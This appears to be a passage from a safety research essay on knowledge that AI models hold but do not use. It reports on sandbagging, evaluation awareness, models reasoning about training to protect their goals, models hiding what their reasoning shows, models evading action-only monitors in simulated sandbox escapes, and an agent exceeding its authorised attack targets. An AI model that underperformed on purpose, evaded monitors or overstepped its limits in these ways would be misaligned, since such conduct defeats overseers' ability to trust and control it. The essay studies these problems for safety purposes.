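METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the August argument in October. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

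Jurkovic and colleagues' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic is therefore the one that would be weakened most if the model had knowledge it did not use. If they had relied mainly on safeguards, an unexpected gain in ability would have mattered less, as long as the safeguards still worked against a more capable model.

A small gain matters most near a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the risk that models automate AI research. METR had much more access for this review. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If reviewers can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on, a few extra points from elicitation could determine whether they judge that it has crossed.

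Developers set out in their safety frameworks what they will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's current framework has few fixed rules and describes its basic principle as flexibility combined with a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months and to work towards regular outside review. Under such a framework, how much elicitation a company must do before calling a model incapable depends largely on what the company and its reviewers find convincing.

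Evaluators may also lack a good test. Anthropic measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions well enough to get away with them. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic judged the model so "under-elicited" that it undermined confidence in the result, and had no alternative test.

Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use should matter more for misuse than for misalignment. A person who wants to misuse a model can try hundreds of prompts, so the relevant ability is the most that person could get the model to do. A misaligned model gets no such help, so if it represents how a monitoring system works but can't connect this to its choice of actions, it can't use the representation to evade the monitor. This is a good defence of Anthropic's first claim, but only while real use resembles the tests. A deployed agent may think for longer, keep notes or see worked examples.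 In the grid experiments, worked examples increased the models' use of a map without improving the map.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can produce the same low scores as inert knowledge. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by Kumari, describes a warning in Anthropic's report that a model might do this on a person's instructions or by its own choice. If a model works out the right answer in order to avoid it, editing its representation of that answer should change its response, whereas the same edit should have no effect if the knowledge is inert. But a sandbagging model could also guess at random. It would then be using its knowledge that it was in a test but not its knowledge of the subject, so the edit should again have no effect.

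### Knowledge of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use. Unlike most knowledge, it does less harm if the model doesn't use it. If a model represents that it is in a test without changing its behaviour, its results are still a guide to real use, but they may not be if the representation affects how it behaves.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes that it suspects a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this for six models in November 2026. In one test, the models wrote such suspicions in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%. Suspicion was at least twice as common in the test for every model, so it partly tracked the model's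 real situation. But it also arose during real work, and a model that mistakes real use for a test may be more willing to do something harmful.

These counts miss suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts where the model wrote down no suspicion, but warned that this was far from enough. The counts also don't show whether a suspicion affects what the model does. To find out, researchers have to compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion.

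According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion of being tested had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, and that the model generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test. This comparison could mislead, because the situations that arouse suspicion may also be the ones in which the safe choice is most obvious. Intervening on the model's activations avoids that problem. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being tested, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. If random edits of the same size have less effect, this suggests that those representations affected its behaviour.

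Anthropic got a different result by editing text. In some cybersecurity exercises, Claude models took offensive actions that Anthropic later judged to be misaligned. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The model may still have thought a simulation was possible, though, and one transcript can't show how often this happens.

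A model can also recognise a test correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. OpenAI describes how a model might realise that a test concerns alignment but conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when it actually rewards refusing dangerous ones. Evaluators who ask only whether the model knows it is being tested would miss the error that determines its answer. After training that focused on capabilities, some of the model's reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

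Models can use what they know about testing to protect a goal. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how often it was deceptive, so these results don't show how often it would underperform on purpose in ordinary use.

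In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would shape later models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that other models have also considered future checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, and have sometimes described them as later versions of themselves.

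GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, so its picture of training may have had no influence on most of its actions, or an influence that it didn't write down. A test that measures only how often a model acts on such a picture could give a low figure even if the model already has most of what it needs to do so more often. But many models can explain how training works, and this knowledge alone is weak evidence of how they will behave.

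In February, after reviewing Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked for deeper work on evaluation awareness. That work may be more pressing now, because OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Monitors that read activations

Developers also use monitors to catch harmful behaviour while a model is working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Activations can provide some of that evidence, but a monitor that reads them may raise an alarm over a representation that doesn't affect the model's actions.

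Suppose an agent reads a password in 500 of 10,000 steps and misuses it in five. A probe that detects 90% of the passwords raises 450 alarms and catches four or five misuses. About 99% of the alarms involve no misuse, even though the model represented a password each time. The developer could raise the alarm only when the agent also sends the password somewhere, but an ordinary monitor could detect that without reading any activations.

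The monitor can also miss knowledge that the model uses if the model relies on another copy or encoding of it. The first linear probes on Othello networks missed an accurate representation of the board in this way. A developer could test for both errors by editing the representation that the monitor reads and checking whether the harmful behaviour changes. If it does, the monitor is more likely to be tracking something that drives the behaviour, though a representation that has no effect in one task may still matter in another.

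Anthropic already uses such monitors. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey reported that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of monitors in production, but that the team didn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain false details, and a monitor must distinguish an agent that plans to delete a file from one that plans to keep it.

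### Visible reasoning and knowledge that stays silent

Monitors can also read a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended doing this alongside other methods, and called it imperfect and possibly fragile. If a model can use a piece of knowledge only after writing it down, anyone who reads its reasoning can see that knowledge. In the experiments with invented couples, for example, models that had learned two facts separately could combine them only if they wrote out the first. This limitation makes a model easier to oversee. As models get better at using knowledge without writing it down, they will have fewer unused world models, but monitors will see less of the knowledge the models use.

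There are signs that this is already happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escapes from weak sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

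OpenAI's tests show how quickly models' control over their reasoning has improved. In a study with several universities, OpenAI's researchers asked 13 models to change how they reasoned, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking later succeeded 1.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

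A model that changes its reasoning when instructed to won't necessarily hide anything on its own initiative, but models do leave information out without being told to. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, an auditor who read only the model's reasoning would have wrongly classed the hint as unused.

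Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In one of the institute's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, or the two models may have overlooked the same problems because they come from the same family. In other published tests, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. The UK institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

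### Reasons to expect a smaller effect on risk

Even if models have a lot of knowledge they don't use, much of it may take too much work to activate. An attacker who needs thousands of fine-tuning examples must first find or produce thousands of correct answers, which takes much of the expertise the model was supposed to provide. The model's unused knowledge would save the attacker little work. Only knowledge that a reminder, longer thinking or a few examples can bring out would make a model much more dangerous at short notice.

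Developers already use much of this low-effort elicitation before release. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning settings, and it has let some outside testers use models that had not had safety training. If the 15 passes in the earlier example came after such efforts, perhaps only a tenth of the inert failures would still be recoverable, and the score would rise to 18 instead of 28. That gain would be smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

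Some routine checks can't detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. According to thezvi, Anthropic used a model to look for sandbagging and refusals in 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests on versions of Opus 4.6. Such a check may catch a model that refuses a task or writes that it is holding back. But if a model failed because it never used what it represents, its transcript would look as if it lacked the knowledge.

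The inability argument will also matter less as models become more capable. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI responded with more monitoring and alignment checks. Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, it no longer needs to show that the model lacks it, so underestimating that ability does less damage to the safety case. Underestimation remains a problem for any higher threshold the model has not yet reached.

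Unused world models may cause more harm by making agents unreliable than by hiding dangerous abilities. In another of the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra had permission to attack only certain targets. It completed a full attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express reports that the model often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning but exceeded them anyway. When the researchers stated that anything not listed was off limits, such attacks became much less common. The new wording may have led the model to apply a limit it already represented, or it may have clarified a limit that had been ambiguous.

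*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes a model's ability to explain what an action would cause from how much that understanding affects its choices. The effect may weaken during a long effort to get past an obstacle. If so, asking an agent about consequences before it starts work could make it look safer than it is. A better test would pause the agent just before a risky step, ask one copy what the step would do, and let another copy continue without seeing the question. If the first copy described the harm correctly and the second caused it anyway, training the model to predict consequences more accurately would probably not help. The developer would do better to block the step or require a person to approve it.
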